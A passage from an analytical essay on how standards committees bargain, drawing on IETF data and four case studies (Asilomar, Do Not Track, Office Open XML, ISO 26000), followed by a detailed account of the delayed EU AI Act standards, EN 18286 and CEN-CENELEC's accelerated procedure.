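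A lenient committee is therefore not necessarily a sign of a bad standard. But this is a correlation among bodies that sponsors chose, so it doesn't show that making a strict body more lenient would improve its standards. Chiao and colleagues also found that a body's orientation was less strongly correlated with the concessions it demanded when sponsors had only a few bodies to choose from, as they do for European harmonised standards.

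Aija Leiponen studied wireless telecommunications, where companies cooperate in industry alliances as well as in the formal standards committee. According to Simcoe's summary of her 2008 article, a company's position in the network of alliances was correlated with the success of its proposals. Alliances may help a company win support before the formal meeting begins. It is also possible that companies with good technology attract more allies and would have succeeded without them.

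For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed American and European firms about their involvement in ISO and IEC standards. They found that European firms tended to be more successful at influencing the standards, and they attribute this to how countries organise standardisation at home. A typical European country has one central standards body, which can tell firms early about an international proposal and present a single national position. The United States has many competing standards organisations, so American firms tend to hear about proposals later and find it harder to present a shared position.

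This complicates Krasner's argument that powerful states choose among the acceptable agreements. American firms had a huge home market and plenty of technical expertise, but these did not guarantee them influence in a committee of national bodies. The survey relies partly on firms' own accounts of their influence, and it predates the current AI committees. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the country with the leading AI developers will get its way at ISO and IEC.

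### Does endorsement make anyone follow?

The delays Simcoe found are some evidence that a committee's endorsement matters, since companies would have little reason to fight over a standard if endorsement changed nothing. The gap in delay between standards and other documents grew as more companies took part. Patents also cited the standards in his sample about twice as often as the non-standards documents, while academic articles cited the two at similar rates. This suggests that standards have more commercial influence, but it doesn't show that endorsement caused it, because working groups may make standards out of ideas that would have been important anyway.

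Marc Rysman and Simcoe tried to separate these explanations in a 2008 study of patents connected with standards. They compared how often later patents cited these patents before and after a standards body became involved. As Simcoe describes the findings, the bodies had picked patents that were already better than average, but citations also increased after standardisation. The increase is evidence that endorsement does more than identify the better patents. It is only indirect evidence of adoption, because a citation shows that an inventor had to take account of the technology, but a company can cite a patent without following the standard.

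Simcoe says there is little evidence on the economic impact of endorsement. He expects a simple endorsement to be enough where each user gains a lot from being compatible with the others. Software companies, for example, can bring their products to a "plug fest" to see whether they work together. Where those gains are smaller, he thinks certification can give companies another reason to comply, particularly if consumers recognise the label.

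### From internet protocols to safety tests

Simcoe's IETF evidence comes from compatibility standards, which users have their own reasons to follow. He could therefore study bargaining without accounting for cheating after the vote. Users' incentive to comply also limits what the study can tell us about AI safety, where cheating may be the larger problem.

Fearon's argument implies that a developer that expects to get away with running a test carelessly has less reason to hold out in the committee. A quick agreement on AI safety could therefore mean that the parties had little to disagree about, or that they didn't expect anyone to enforce the result. Simcoe thinks his own argument extends to certification programmes and codes of conduct, but that conflict there may show up as poor compliance, forum shopping or competing standards rather than delay.

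Some AI standards resemble internet protocols. Developers, regulators and researchers who exchange incident reports all benefit from using the same format, and a company that invents its own creates work for itself. Simcoe's results probably apply fairly well to such standards. They apply less well to a rule on how dangerous a model may be before its developer must delay the release, because a developer can gain by being the only one to ignore the rule.

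Multiplying the number of companies on an AI committee by 7.8 days would be a mistake, even for the more compatible kind of standard. At the IETF, the share of companies indicated how much money depended on the result. In AI, large companies may take part in nearly every committee, including those working on uncontroversial definitions, so their presence would be a weaker sign of conflict. A better measure might be how much each company would have to change if a rival's proposal won.

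The finding about academic and non-profit authors may matter more for AI safety than it did for the internet. Consumer groups and trade unions have no patents to license and few commercial favours to offer, so they too may find it hard to win over companies that oppose their proposals. Academic and non-profit authors at the IETF could wait several more months and still get a standard, but groups negotiating under a legal deadline may have to accept a weaker text.

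## Four earlier standards negotiations and how they ended

Simcoe's averages cover hundreds of IETF standards, but they don't show who wrote the draft in a given negotiation, what alternatives the parties had, or why some of them gave way. Four older cases supply some of this detail. Biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. Web companies and privacy groups later failed to agree on online tracking. At ISO, Microsoft won approval for its document format on the second attempt, and experts from 99 countries wrote a standard on social responsibility.

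### Recombinant DNA at Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one species and join it to DNA from another, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment in 1971, after a colleague telephoned to object. Fredrickson (1991) recounts what happened next in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it issued its rules on this research, so he took part in the dispute he describes.

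In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists worldwide to hold off on two kinds of experiments. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA from bacteria or other viruses. The committee also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California.

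Berg drew up the final guest list. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) lists 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists. Science for the People, a group of critical scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate this work alone and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Most of the scientists attending were doing such research or planning to, and the lack of agreed rules was delaying their work.

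A panel on bacteria proposed a long classification of experiments, with precautions for each. Most members of a panel on animal viruses wanted work to resume under the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis, wanted researchers to wait until they had safer organisms to work with. A third panel put many experiments in its highest hazard class, which dismayed researchers without access to the few high-security laboratories. James Watson, who had helped to launch the pause, now wanted to end it without such categories. According to Fredrickson, researchers in each speciality also suspected that outsiders would restrict their work.

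Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, made the dispute easier to settle by promoting another kind of safeguard. Besides containing organisms with walls and filters, researchers could breed bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Specialists in a bacterial virus called lambda worked late that night and had drafted a safer design by morning. In Simcoe's terms this was an efficient concession, because it reduced the danger for those who worried about it and burdened the others relatively little.

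Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, recommended four levels of containment, each adding to the one before:

- minimal risk: laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection
- low risk: restricted access, and no sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth
- moderate risk: gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, and organisms that grow poorly elsewhere
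- high risk: airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, and organisms whose weaknesses researchers have rigorously tested

They advised against a few experiments altogether, such as copying the genes for toxins.

The scale had a precedent in the National Cancer Institute's grading of tumour viruses as low, moderate or high risk. It also let people who disagreed about an experiment agree on the levels first and argue later about which one the experiment belonged in. Berg and colleagues called their placements interim and expected to revise them.

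The turning point was probably the third evening, when a panel of lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, described how courts might hold the scientists liable for accidents, and suggested that even the secretary of labor might gain authority over their experiments. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show they could finish what they had begun. The organising committee spent the night writing a provisional statement.

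The committee had not settled on a voting rule. Berg hoped to reach consensus informally the next morning, before the meeting ended at noon. But Brenner asked him to test support for a sentence saying that the pause was over and work should proceed with safeguards, and an overwhelming majority raised their hands. Berg called the final vote while Stanley Cohen, a pioneer of the technique, protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. Only four or five people voted against the statement. The organisers then redrafted the text to reflect the votes and later letters. They removed a section on monitoring compliance, which the participants had not discussed, and instead attached an outline of a monitoring scheme to their own report.

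Nobody had to obey the statement until NIH, the main funder of the research, took it up. The day after the conference, NIH's new advisory committee adopted it as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Full guidelines followed in June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977), written by one of the Asilomar organisers, describes how they worked. Grant applicants had to estimate the hazards and certify that suitable facilities were available. Each institution had to set up a biohazard committee, and NIH's scientific reviewers checked the applicant's judgement.

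The guidelines had four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, for the standard laboratory bacterium. An experiment with random fragments of bird DNA needed P3 and EK2. A researcher who first purified the fragment to 99 per cent and showed that it was free of harmful genes could lower either the physical or the biological containment by one level. Random fragments of DNA from adult primates needed either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. In January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 organism for approval, so the primate experiments could go ahead only in the few P4 laboratories.

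Tying compliance to funding seems to have made an important difference. A few years earlier, NIH had asked outside researchers who wanted Lewis's viruses to sign a memorandum promising precautions, and a number of signers did not keep to it. Under the guidelines, a laboratory that ignored the rules risked losing its grants. The National Science Foundation, NASA and the Department of Defense applied the guidelines to their own grantees, but compliance remained voluntary for privately funded work. The funding condition has since broadened and, according to Nova Southeastern University's *NIH Guidelines Overview*, covers all such research at any institution that receives NIH money for any of it. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) still lists compliance as mandatory.

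The agreement did not end the dispute with people who had not been at Asilomar. For about five years, towns, states and Congress debated laws on the research, and opponents asked courts to forbid it. NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. Britain wrote its own guidelines, which Singer found broadly similar, although they did not specifically prohibit any experiments.

Later NIH guidelines, including *Appendix G*, call the physical levels Biosafety Levels 1 to 4. In 2023 Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on these, but it had nothing like NIH's grants to make other developers adopt them.

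### Do Not Track at the W3C

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for the web. In 2011 it set up a working group on Do Not Track, a browser setting that would tell websites whether the user agreed to tracking. Browser makers, advertising companies, privacy groups and academics took part.

The group divided the problem between two documents. One described the signal, a short addition to the request a browser sends when it loads a page. This part was fairly easy, and the group had largely finished the text by 2013. W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) records that all the major browsers implemented the signal.

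The other document was supposed to describe how a website should respond to the signal. A site could stop collecting data about the visitor, continue collecting data but stop using it to choose advertisements, or do nothing. Softpedia's *Do Not Track Is Dead as Ad Industry Group Quits Talk* reported that after two years the participants still could not agree on how sites should interpret the user's choice. Even the final text, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), contains only practices to which a site "may claim adherence".

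The parties also fought over the default setting. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal unless the user turned it off. Advertisers objected that such a signal reflected Microsoft's preference rather than the user's. The W3C text partly supported them, because it defined the signal as a record of the user's choice. But leaving the signal off by default also made the choice for users who never opened the settings menu.

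The default mattered because it determined how much revenue a site would lose by honouring the signal. Suppose a site earns half as much from a visitor it can't track. If 10 per cent of visitors send the signal, honouring it reduces the site's revenue by 5 per cent. If most browsers send it by default, and 60 per cent of visitors therefore do, the loss is 30 per cent. A site that would have accepted a 5 per cent loss might well refuse a 30 per cent one. Microsoft abandoned its default in 2015, but the negotiation had largely failed by then.

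The turning point came in September 2013, when the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represented the industry, left the group. Several privacy advocates and Peter Swire, one of the chairs, had already left. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reported that Swire doubted the group would succeed. W3C's chief executive promised to carry on "with renewed momentum". Google and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had each supplied two editors for the document on what sites should do. All four had stopped editing it by the end of 2014.

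W3C works by consensus, but it also wants evidence that a specification is in use before making it a full standard. The two documents reached the trial stage in 2015 and 2016 and got no further. W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2016) allotted the group a tenth of one staff member's time. In its last two years the group tried to show that the signal could help websites meet EU rules on consent. It closed on 17 January 2019, and its final note, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, gives insufficient deployment as the reason. Apple removed the setting from Safari the next month. The University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020) points out that the setting could even help a tracker recognise a user, because it was one more detail distinguishing their browser from others.

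Some parties probably preferred no agreement to the ones on offer. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who took part, thought the talks could have succeeded only if failure had been worse for the advertising industry than a deal. Secure Privacy, a company that sells consent software, quotes him and adds that the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed Do Not Track but never received the power to enforce it. Advertisers could therefore continue tracking during the talks and after they failed. In Farrell and Simcoe's terms, B was larger than C for advertisers, so they were not in a battle of the sexes.

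O'Neill, a participant who wanted to keep the group open, wrote in an email that some companies did respond to the signal in some way, including Medium, Twitter and thousands of European sites. The advertising alliance had promised at a White House event in February 2012 to honour a browser setting that users chose for themselves. It may have wanted an agreement on a narrow signal that few people would switch on, but preferred no agreement to one on a signal that most browsers would send. The privacy advocates who left may likewise have preferred no standard to one that let companies claim compliance while they continued to collect data. If so, better drafting would not have helped, because no single text was acceptable to everyone.

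### Office Open XML at ISO

The dispute over Office Open XML, Microsoft's format for documents and spreadsheets, was much closer to an ordinary contest between two designs. In 2006, ISO and IEC had approved a rival format, OpenDocument, which IBM and Sun supported. Some governments were starting to ask suppliers for open formats. National bodies could approve Microsoft's format as a second standard, demand changes, or reject it and leave OpenDocument as the only one.

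Ecma, an industry association, had already published the draft as its own standard and submitted it through a fast-track procedure that skips the early drafting stages. Ecma was therefore in charge of the drafting from the start, and it also wrote the proposed answers to countries' criticisms.

The first ballot lasted five months and closed on 2 September 2007. The table compares the results of that ballot and the later recount with the two parts of the ISO test. Microsoft's *Voting on DIS 29500* reproduces ISO's figures for the first ballot, and ISO (2008) gives those for the recount.

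| | Needed | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour | at least 66.7% | 53% | 75% |
| All votes against | at most 25% | 26% | 14% |

On the day ISO announced the failure, Microsoft's *Strong Global Support for Open XML as It Enters Final Phase* (2007) presented the same ballot as a success, with 51 members and 74 per cent of qualified votes in favour. Both accounts are accurate. If 51 votes were 74 per cent, about 18 countries voted against, and the draft would have passed the test for all votes if one fewer had done so. But it fell far short among the committee's participating members, where just over half of those who voted were in favour. Since there were only 41 participating members, more than half of the 51 supporters must have come from outside the committee.

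Critics had complained about new members before the ballot closed. In Sweden, about 20 companies, many of them Microsoft's business partners, joined the national committee shortly before it voted. Microsoft acknowledged that an employee had offered partners marketing help in return for joining and voting yes. The Swedish standards institute annulled the vote, but its formal reason was that one company had voted more than once. Several countries also became participating members of the international committee during 2007. When the ballot closed, Leenaars (2007), a member of the Internet Society in the Netherlands, wondered in an email titled *ooXML* how many more countries would join before the next meeting.

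Opponents of the format organised too. More than 45,000 people signed a petition against it, according to *OOXML* by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups. Unlike a seat on a national committee, a petition has no weight in an ISO ballot.

The failed ballot had produced about 3,500 comments. Delegates met in Geneva in February 2008 to agree on changes to the text, and national bodies then had 30 days to reconsider their votes. When that period ended on 29 March, the draft passed both parts of the test.

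Countries were revising votes they had already cast, so persuading those that had voted no probably mattered more at this stage than recruiting new voters. Countries with technical objections could point to the changes they won at the meeting as a public reason to switch. The votes alone don't show how many countries switched because the text had improved and how many because of lobbying at home. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval, but Thomasnet's *ISO and IEC Members Approve Publishing of Open XML Standard* reports that no appeal received the required two-thirds support from members of the ISO and IEC technical boards.

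ISO's approval helped Microsoft meet governments' demands for an open format, but Office's market share did far more to spread its format. Most people who wrote documents used Office, which had saved files in a version of the format since the 2007 edition. The published standard has a strict version and a transitional one that keeps older features, and Office still saves in the transitional version by default. OpenDocument also remained a standard.

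### ISO 26000 on social responsibility

During that dispute, another ISO group, which was developing ISO 26000, was trying to prevent any single interest from dominating its work. The standard gives organisations guidance on matters such as labour practices, human rights and the environment. Business Leadership Today (2010) describes the working group as the largest and most broadly based that had ever developed an ISO standard. By July 2010 it had 450 experts and 210 observers.

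The group sorted its members into six categories: industry, government, labour, consumers, non-governmental organisations, and a mixed category of service, support and research. It also aimed for a balance of regions and of men and women. A national body could appoint up to six experts, one for each category, so a company that persuaded 20 business partners to join its national committee would still have had trouble filling the country's delegation with allies. The Brazilian and Swedish standards bodies led the group jointly.

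The options ranged from no standard at all, to general advice, to requirements that auditors could check. Work began in 2005, and the group needed more than three years to produce a text that was ready to become a committee draft. The participants approved the move to a committee draft at a meeting in Santiago in September 2008, and ISO (2008) presented the approval as a sign of growing consensus among the stakeholder groups.

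The leaders followed the usual ISO decision rule but added an informal check. More than two thirds of the participating members supported the draft in February 2010. Before moving it to its final stage, the leaders also reviewed the views of 42 international organisations that had helped to write it but had no vote (ISO, 2010). This gave consumer and labour associations some protection against a majority of countries, although the rules did not require the leaders to consult them.

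A drafting task force wrote the text. ANSI's *ISO Confirms International Standard on Social Responsibility as Final Draft* (2010) reports that the vote had brought in 2,650 comments, and that the task force was to prepare proposals on the main topics for a meeting in Copenhagen that May. With so many comments, choosing the main topics gave the task force considerable influence. The group approved the revised text in Copenhagen, and the last ballot closed on 12 September. Pro Bono Australia's *Social Responsibility Standard* (2010) gives the result as 66 countries in favour, 5 against and 11 abstaining. That is 93 per cent of the votes cast, though ISO gives 94 per cent.

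The parties reached this agreement on a standard that offers no certification. ISO 26000 contains recommendations rather than requirements, and its own text says it is unsuitable for certification or for use in regulations and contracts. ISO's management had decided on guidance before the working group started, so this was a condition of the negotiation rather than a late compromise. It left the parties with much less to lose. Employers did not have to fear that customers would demand a certificate, and governments could vote for the text without exposing their exporters to a new audit.

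It also left trade unions and consumer groups with little they could do with the result. A union can quote ISO 26000 to an employer, but the employer can truthfully answer that it contains no requirements. Some supporters of certification pursued it elsewhere. Denmark, for example, published a national standard based on ISO 26000 against which auditors can certify organizations. This was a form of forum shopping, though for a stricter rule than the international group could offer.

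### Wanting an agreement, writing it and making it bind

These four cases can show that an outcome is possible, and they can count against a claim that something always happens. They can't establish what makes a negotiation succeed, because they were chosen for their contrasts. They differ in decade, number of parties, money involved and technical difficulty, so many explanations would fit all of them.

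| | Did the parties want an agreement? | Who held the pen? | What made the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | Nearly all who attended did | The organisers, overnight and afterwards | Conditions on research grants |
| Do Not Track | Some preferred none to the terms on offer | Editors from several organisations, most of whom left | Nothing |
| Office Open XML | Microsoft did, but supporters of the rival format did not | Ecma | Nothing formal, though most people already used Office |
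| ISO 26000 | Most did, provided it was only guidance | A drafting task force | Nothing |

Whether the parties wanted an agreement depended heavily on what would happen without one. At Asilomar, the experiments had already stopped, so delay hurt the scientists negotiating. During the Do Not Track talks, advertisers kept tracking users, so delay hurt only the users and the groups representing them. AI developers who keep releasing models while they discuss a safety standard are closer to the advertisers' position, unless a regulator or customer is waiting for the result.

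Writing the draft was an advantage when the other parties needed a text. The Asilomar organisers got a statement close to the one they had written overnight, and Microsoft's format survived thousands of comments. The Do Not Track editors also wrote the drafts but gained little from it, because websites could ignore them.

Broader and more formal votes did not reliably produce more binding results. A show of hands among invited guests led to rules that still govern American laboratories, while the ballot on ISO 26000, with 66 countries in favour, produced only advice. ISO 26000 may have won so many votes partly because nobody would enforce it, as one would expect from Fearon's argument.

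The guests at Asilomar also agreed quickly partly because potential critics were absent. They took less than four days to settle questions that the public then argued over for five years. The ISO 26000 group, which included its critics in the negotiations, took five years to reach agreement.

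## European technical standards for the AI Act

The European standards that support the EU's AI Act are meant to be used to check companies, whereas ISO 26000 won broad support partly because nobody could use it that way. JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, has been writing the AI Act standards since the European Commission requested them on 22 May 2023. By October 2026, only one, EN 18286, had legal effect.

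The standards cover AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk based on their purpose. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit checks, education, law enforcement and migration among the high-risk uses, along with AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. General-purpose models come under separate rules, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for them.

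### From a request to the Official Journal

The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and to allow human oversight. It doesn't specify how accurate a program that ranks job applicants must be, or how many of its decisions one person can sensibly supervise. JTC 21 has to turn these requirements into something a company can carry out and an auditor can check. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, pointed out in a 2025 letter to the Commission that this work involves broad choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones.

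National bodies vote on each draft during the public enquiry, and normally again in a formal vote, before CEN and CENELEC publish it as a European standard. The standard has no special legal effect until the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first reviews the standard's substance and cites it only if it accurately reflects the Act. This gives the Commission considerable power over a text that it doesn't draft or vote on. Most companies want the standard for its legal effect, so a version that passes the vote but fails the review is much less useful to them.

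The Commission's decision on whether to cite a standard limits what a drafter can usefully propose. In the earlier example of ten national bodies, any testing period from 1 to 15 days would pass the vote. If the Commission would cite only a standard that required at least 10 days, a drafter who wanted a citation would have to propose 10 to 15 days. If the Commission insisted on 20 days, no text could both pass the vote and be cited.

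### Why a voluntary standard becomes the safest choice

Under the presumption of conformity, a company that follows a cited standard doesn't have to persuade the authorities that its methods are good enough. Suppose a firm sells software for ranking job applicants. Following the standard would cost it €300,000, while its own quality system would cost €200,000. If there is a 10 per cent chance that an authority will reject the firm's own system, and rejection would cost €1.5 million in lost sales and extra work, the expected cost of using that system is €350,000. The standard is cheaper if the chance of rejection is above about 7 per cent. A small firm might choose the standard even if the chance were lower, because a single rejection could bankrupt it.

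This advantage grows if most providers use the same standard, because auditors learn how to check it and customers start asking for it by name. A firm with an unusual system has to explain it to each auditor and customer. The citation makes one text an obvious focal point, and the presumption gives each company a reason to choose it even before the others do.

According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), EN 18286 brings a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. The requirements for the AI system itself are in Articles 9 to 15, and the European Commission notes in its revised request that a standard creates a presumption only for the requirements it covers. A provider could therefore comply with EN 18286 and still have to prove separately that its product is accurate and secure.

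### Why Europe did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001

CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard unchanged, modify it, or write a new one. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would have saved time and pleased companies that had already organised their work around it. But ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard for an organisation pursuing its own objectives, and it defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, while the Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm.

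The difference matters when what is good for the company isn't good for the people its system affects. A recruitment program that wrongly rejects many older applicants may still fill every vacancy quickly and cheaply. The employer could see this as a small risk to its objectives, although it is a serious risk to the applicants' rights. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for organisations to assess effects on individuals and society, but it leaves them considerable freedom in how they act on the results.

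The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which iTeh's online catalogue reproduces in part, equates quality with meeting all the Act's requirements for providers, so a company can't satisfy the standard by setting itself modest goals and meeting those. The draft explicitly covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It has clauses on checking suppliers, controlling changes to an AI system, monitoring the system after sale and reporting serious incidents.

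The draft also contains an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. Companies that had backed the international standard can therefore reuse much of their existing paperwork and add what is missing.

Another annex describes how to consult people about fundamental rights. It is "informative", meaning it gives guidance and contains no requirements, so a provider would not breach the standard by ignoring the consultation procedures in this version of the annex. The consumer organisation ANEC, which had pressed for clear requirements, welcomed the finished standard in a statement that CEN-CENELEC published.

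EN 18286 also depended on standards that were not yet finished. The draft refers readers to EN 18228, a planned standard on risk management, for more information about fundamental rights. EN 18228 was still a working draft when EN 18286 went out for public enquiry, so national bodies had to judge EN 18286 without knowing what EN 18228 would require.

### Six late drafts and a shortcut

The Commission originally wanted all the standards by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, JTC 21 missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) puts the average time for setting a European standard at six years, and the Commission had allowed less than two, so the delays don't show that members were holding out against each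 other.

In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive "for information and final comments". If a draft did well in the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote.

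A committee may normally skip that vote only if it has accepted no technical changes. Under the October decision, JTC 21 will save any comments from the enquiry for the next edition, which it will start preparing as soon as the first is published.

Suppose a draft standard lets one employee supervise 500 automated decisions an hour, and a trade union shows during the enquiry that nobody can properly check more than 100. Even if everyone on the committee agrees with the union, the published standard will still allow 500. By the time the next edition is ready, companies will have hired staff and designed software around the higher figure, so they will have more reason to oppose the change than before publication, and the union will need to win support for altering a standard already in use.

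The shortcut also changes what a national body should do in the enquiry. Normally it can vote yes, submit criticisms and vote on the revised text later. Without that later vote, its only way to stop a serious flaw reaching the first edition is to vote no and hope that enough others do the same. This could lead to more no votes, and a failed enquiry would add more time than the shortcut saves.

The small drafting group raises a different problem, because it has the influence that comes with writing the text and only experts who were already active could join it. This restriction makes sense if the aim is to finish quickly, since newcomers would need months to catch up, but it also favours organisations that could afford to send somebody to meetings for years. Experts outside the group can comment only on a complete text, when little time is left to propose another.

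CEN and CENELEC defend the measures as exceptional and temporary. They point out that the working groups still see every draft before the enquiry, that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders, and that they consulted organisations representing small firms, consumers and workers before deciding. They also argue that the EU urgently needs the standards, which is reasonable because a company without a standard has to interpret the Act by itself. But their defence says little about whether comments can still change the first edition, which is mainly what the shortcut affects. It mostly concerns who can comment.

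### Did the countries vote twice on EN 18286?

The draft of EN 18286 was ready for public enquiry two weeks after the October decision, so the small group probably did not write it. CEN and CENELEC could still have published it without a second vote.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | National bodies comment and vote in the public enquiry |
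| 11 June 2026 | The formal approval stage closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | The standard takes legal effect after its citation in the Official Journal |

iTeh's catalogue record for June 2026 gives the standard's stage as "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval". That stage closed 20 weeks after the enquiry ended, which left enough time to revise the text and hold the usual eight-week vote. A formal vote therefore probably took place. But the record gives neither a ballot result nor the date on which voting opened, and a catalogue might use the same label for a draft that skipped the vote.

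If the countries voted again after the enquiry, JTC 21 was free to correct the draft in response to their comments. If they did not, the standard that companies now follow is essentially the draft of October 2025, and the criticisms remain to be addressed in the second edition.

Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption to 12 July 2026, almost 38 months after the Commission's request. The adoption came 15 months after the original deadline, but the process was still much faster than the European average.

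### How late standards postponed the law

The rules for high-risk systems were due to begin after a transition period of two or three years, as Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues noted in a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The earlier date was 2 August 2026, but the EU changed it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that entered into force only six days before, on 27 July.

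The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit checks, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, list late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

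Delays at JTC 21 can postpone the law itself, unlike delays at an ordinary standards committee. A war of attrition ends because delay hurts both sides, but a company that dislikes the law gains if it is postponed, so it has less reason to compromise. Nobody has shown that companies slowed JTC 21 down for this purpose. But the Omnibus showed that late standards can lead to a later law, and participants may remember this in future negotiations.

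Some providers can benefit from the postponement long after the new date. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market by then generally comes under the rules only if its provider later makes significant changes to its design. A recruitment program launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, while the same type of program launched in January 2028 would have to comply immediately. Under the original timetable, both would have had to comply.

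The legislators reduced the incentive to stall by setting fixed dates for the rules to start. If they had tied the start to publication of the standards, each month of disagreement would have delayed the rules by a month. Instead, the rules will apply in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready, and companies without standards will have to show compliance in some other way. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension. If companies expect no extension, they will have a reason to agree on the standards, because delay will hurt them.

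In October 2026, the European Parliament described all the requested standards except EN 18286 as still under development, including those on risk management, cybersecurity and logging. EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its public enquiry to legal effect. At the same pace, another draft would have had to enter its enquiry by 18 December 2026 to take effect by 2 December 2027, and companies would then have had no time to put it into practice. Skipping the formal vote would save some weeks, which helps explain why CEN and CENELEC chose that shortcut despite its drawbacks.

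### The Commission's proposal for faster standards

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation. It aims to cut the average development time from six years to four and to help smaller firms take part. EN 18286 already took less than four years, so meeting that target would not have delivered the AI standards on time.

The proposal includes clearer deadlines, but a deadline has little force if nothing happens when a committee misses it. JTC 21 missed two, and the EU responded by extending the first and later postponing the law. The proposal would also clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications", technical requirements that it adopts itself when standards aren't ready. Farrell and Simcoe similarly suggest that a government agency announce a date after which it will choose the standard. Committee members would have good reason to finish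 in time if they expect the Commission to write something worse than their likely compromise, but those who expect it to favour their side would have a reason to let the deadline pass.

The Brussels Times reports three further changes: companies could use interim results to support a claim of conformity, the EU could make wider use of outside technical specifications, and other standards organisations could contribute. Interim results would help companies waiting for a final text. They would also give more influence to whoever writes the early drafts, because companies would start building around those drafts before any final vote.

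The other two changes would weaken the position of CEN and CENELEC as the main route to European legal recognition. A developer losing the argument in JTC 21 might then look for a friendlier organisation, as in Lerner and Tirole's model of forum shopping. How serious this becomes will depend on the conditions for accepting outside texts. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must still agree to the proposal, so it may come too late for the current AI drafts.

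### Who takes part and who can see the drafts

CEN and CENELEC say that JTC 21 has attracted wider participation than any earlier European work on AI standards, with members from industry, small firms, universities and civil society. Wide participation can still be unbalanced. If a committee has 50 company experts and one trade unionist, both groups are represented, but the unionist can't attend several working groups at once or write as many comments as the 50 experts.

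JTC 21 created a Task Group on Inclusiveness to help less experienced participants. The group has produced explanatory material, organised workshops, run surveys and published a regular newsletter. These activities make the process easier to understand and join, but they don't pay for an expert's time over several years or give votes to groups that have none.

The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), distributed by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), warns that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards bodies for details. Confidentiality lets delegates try out a compromise without first having to defend it in public, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing which organisation asked for a weaker clause or what it offered in return.

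Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence in EU politics. According to the Commission's account, which the European Ombudsman published, the group sent the Commission written questions in December 2024 while finishing a report on AI standards, and met officials the following month. In July 2025 it complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that the Commission had not ensured that the standard-setting process was inclusive, transparent and accountable.

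The complaint had to target the Commission because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations and the Ombudsman supervises only EU institutions. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September, sent the Commission a list of questions and asked to inspect documents (Anjinho, 2025). The Commission answered that it isn't responsible for how the standards are drafted, according to MLex's *EU Commission says it's not responsible for drafting AI law standards*.

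That correctly describes who writes the text, but the Commission requested the standards, sends observers to the meetings and decides whether each finished standard should have legal effect. If the law allows, it could make transparency part of its requests. Otherwise, there may be nobody outside the standards organisations who can require transparency while the important choices are still open.

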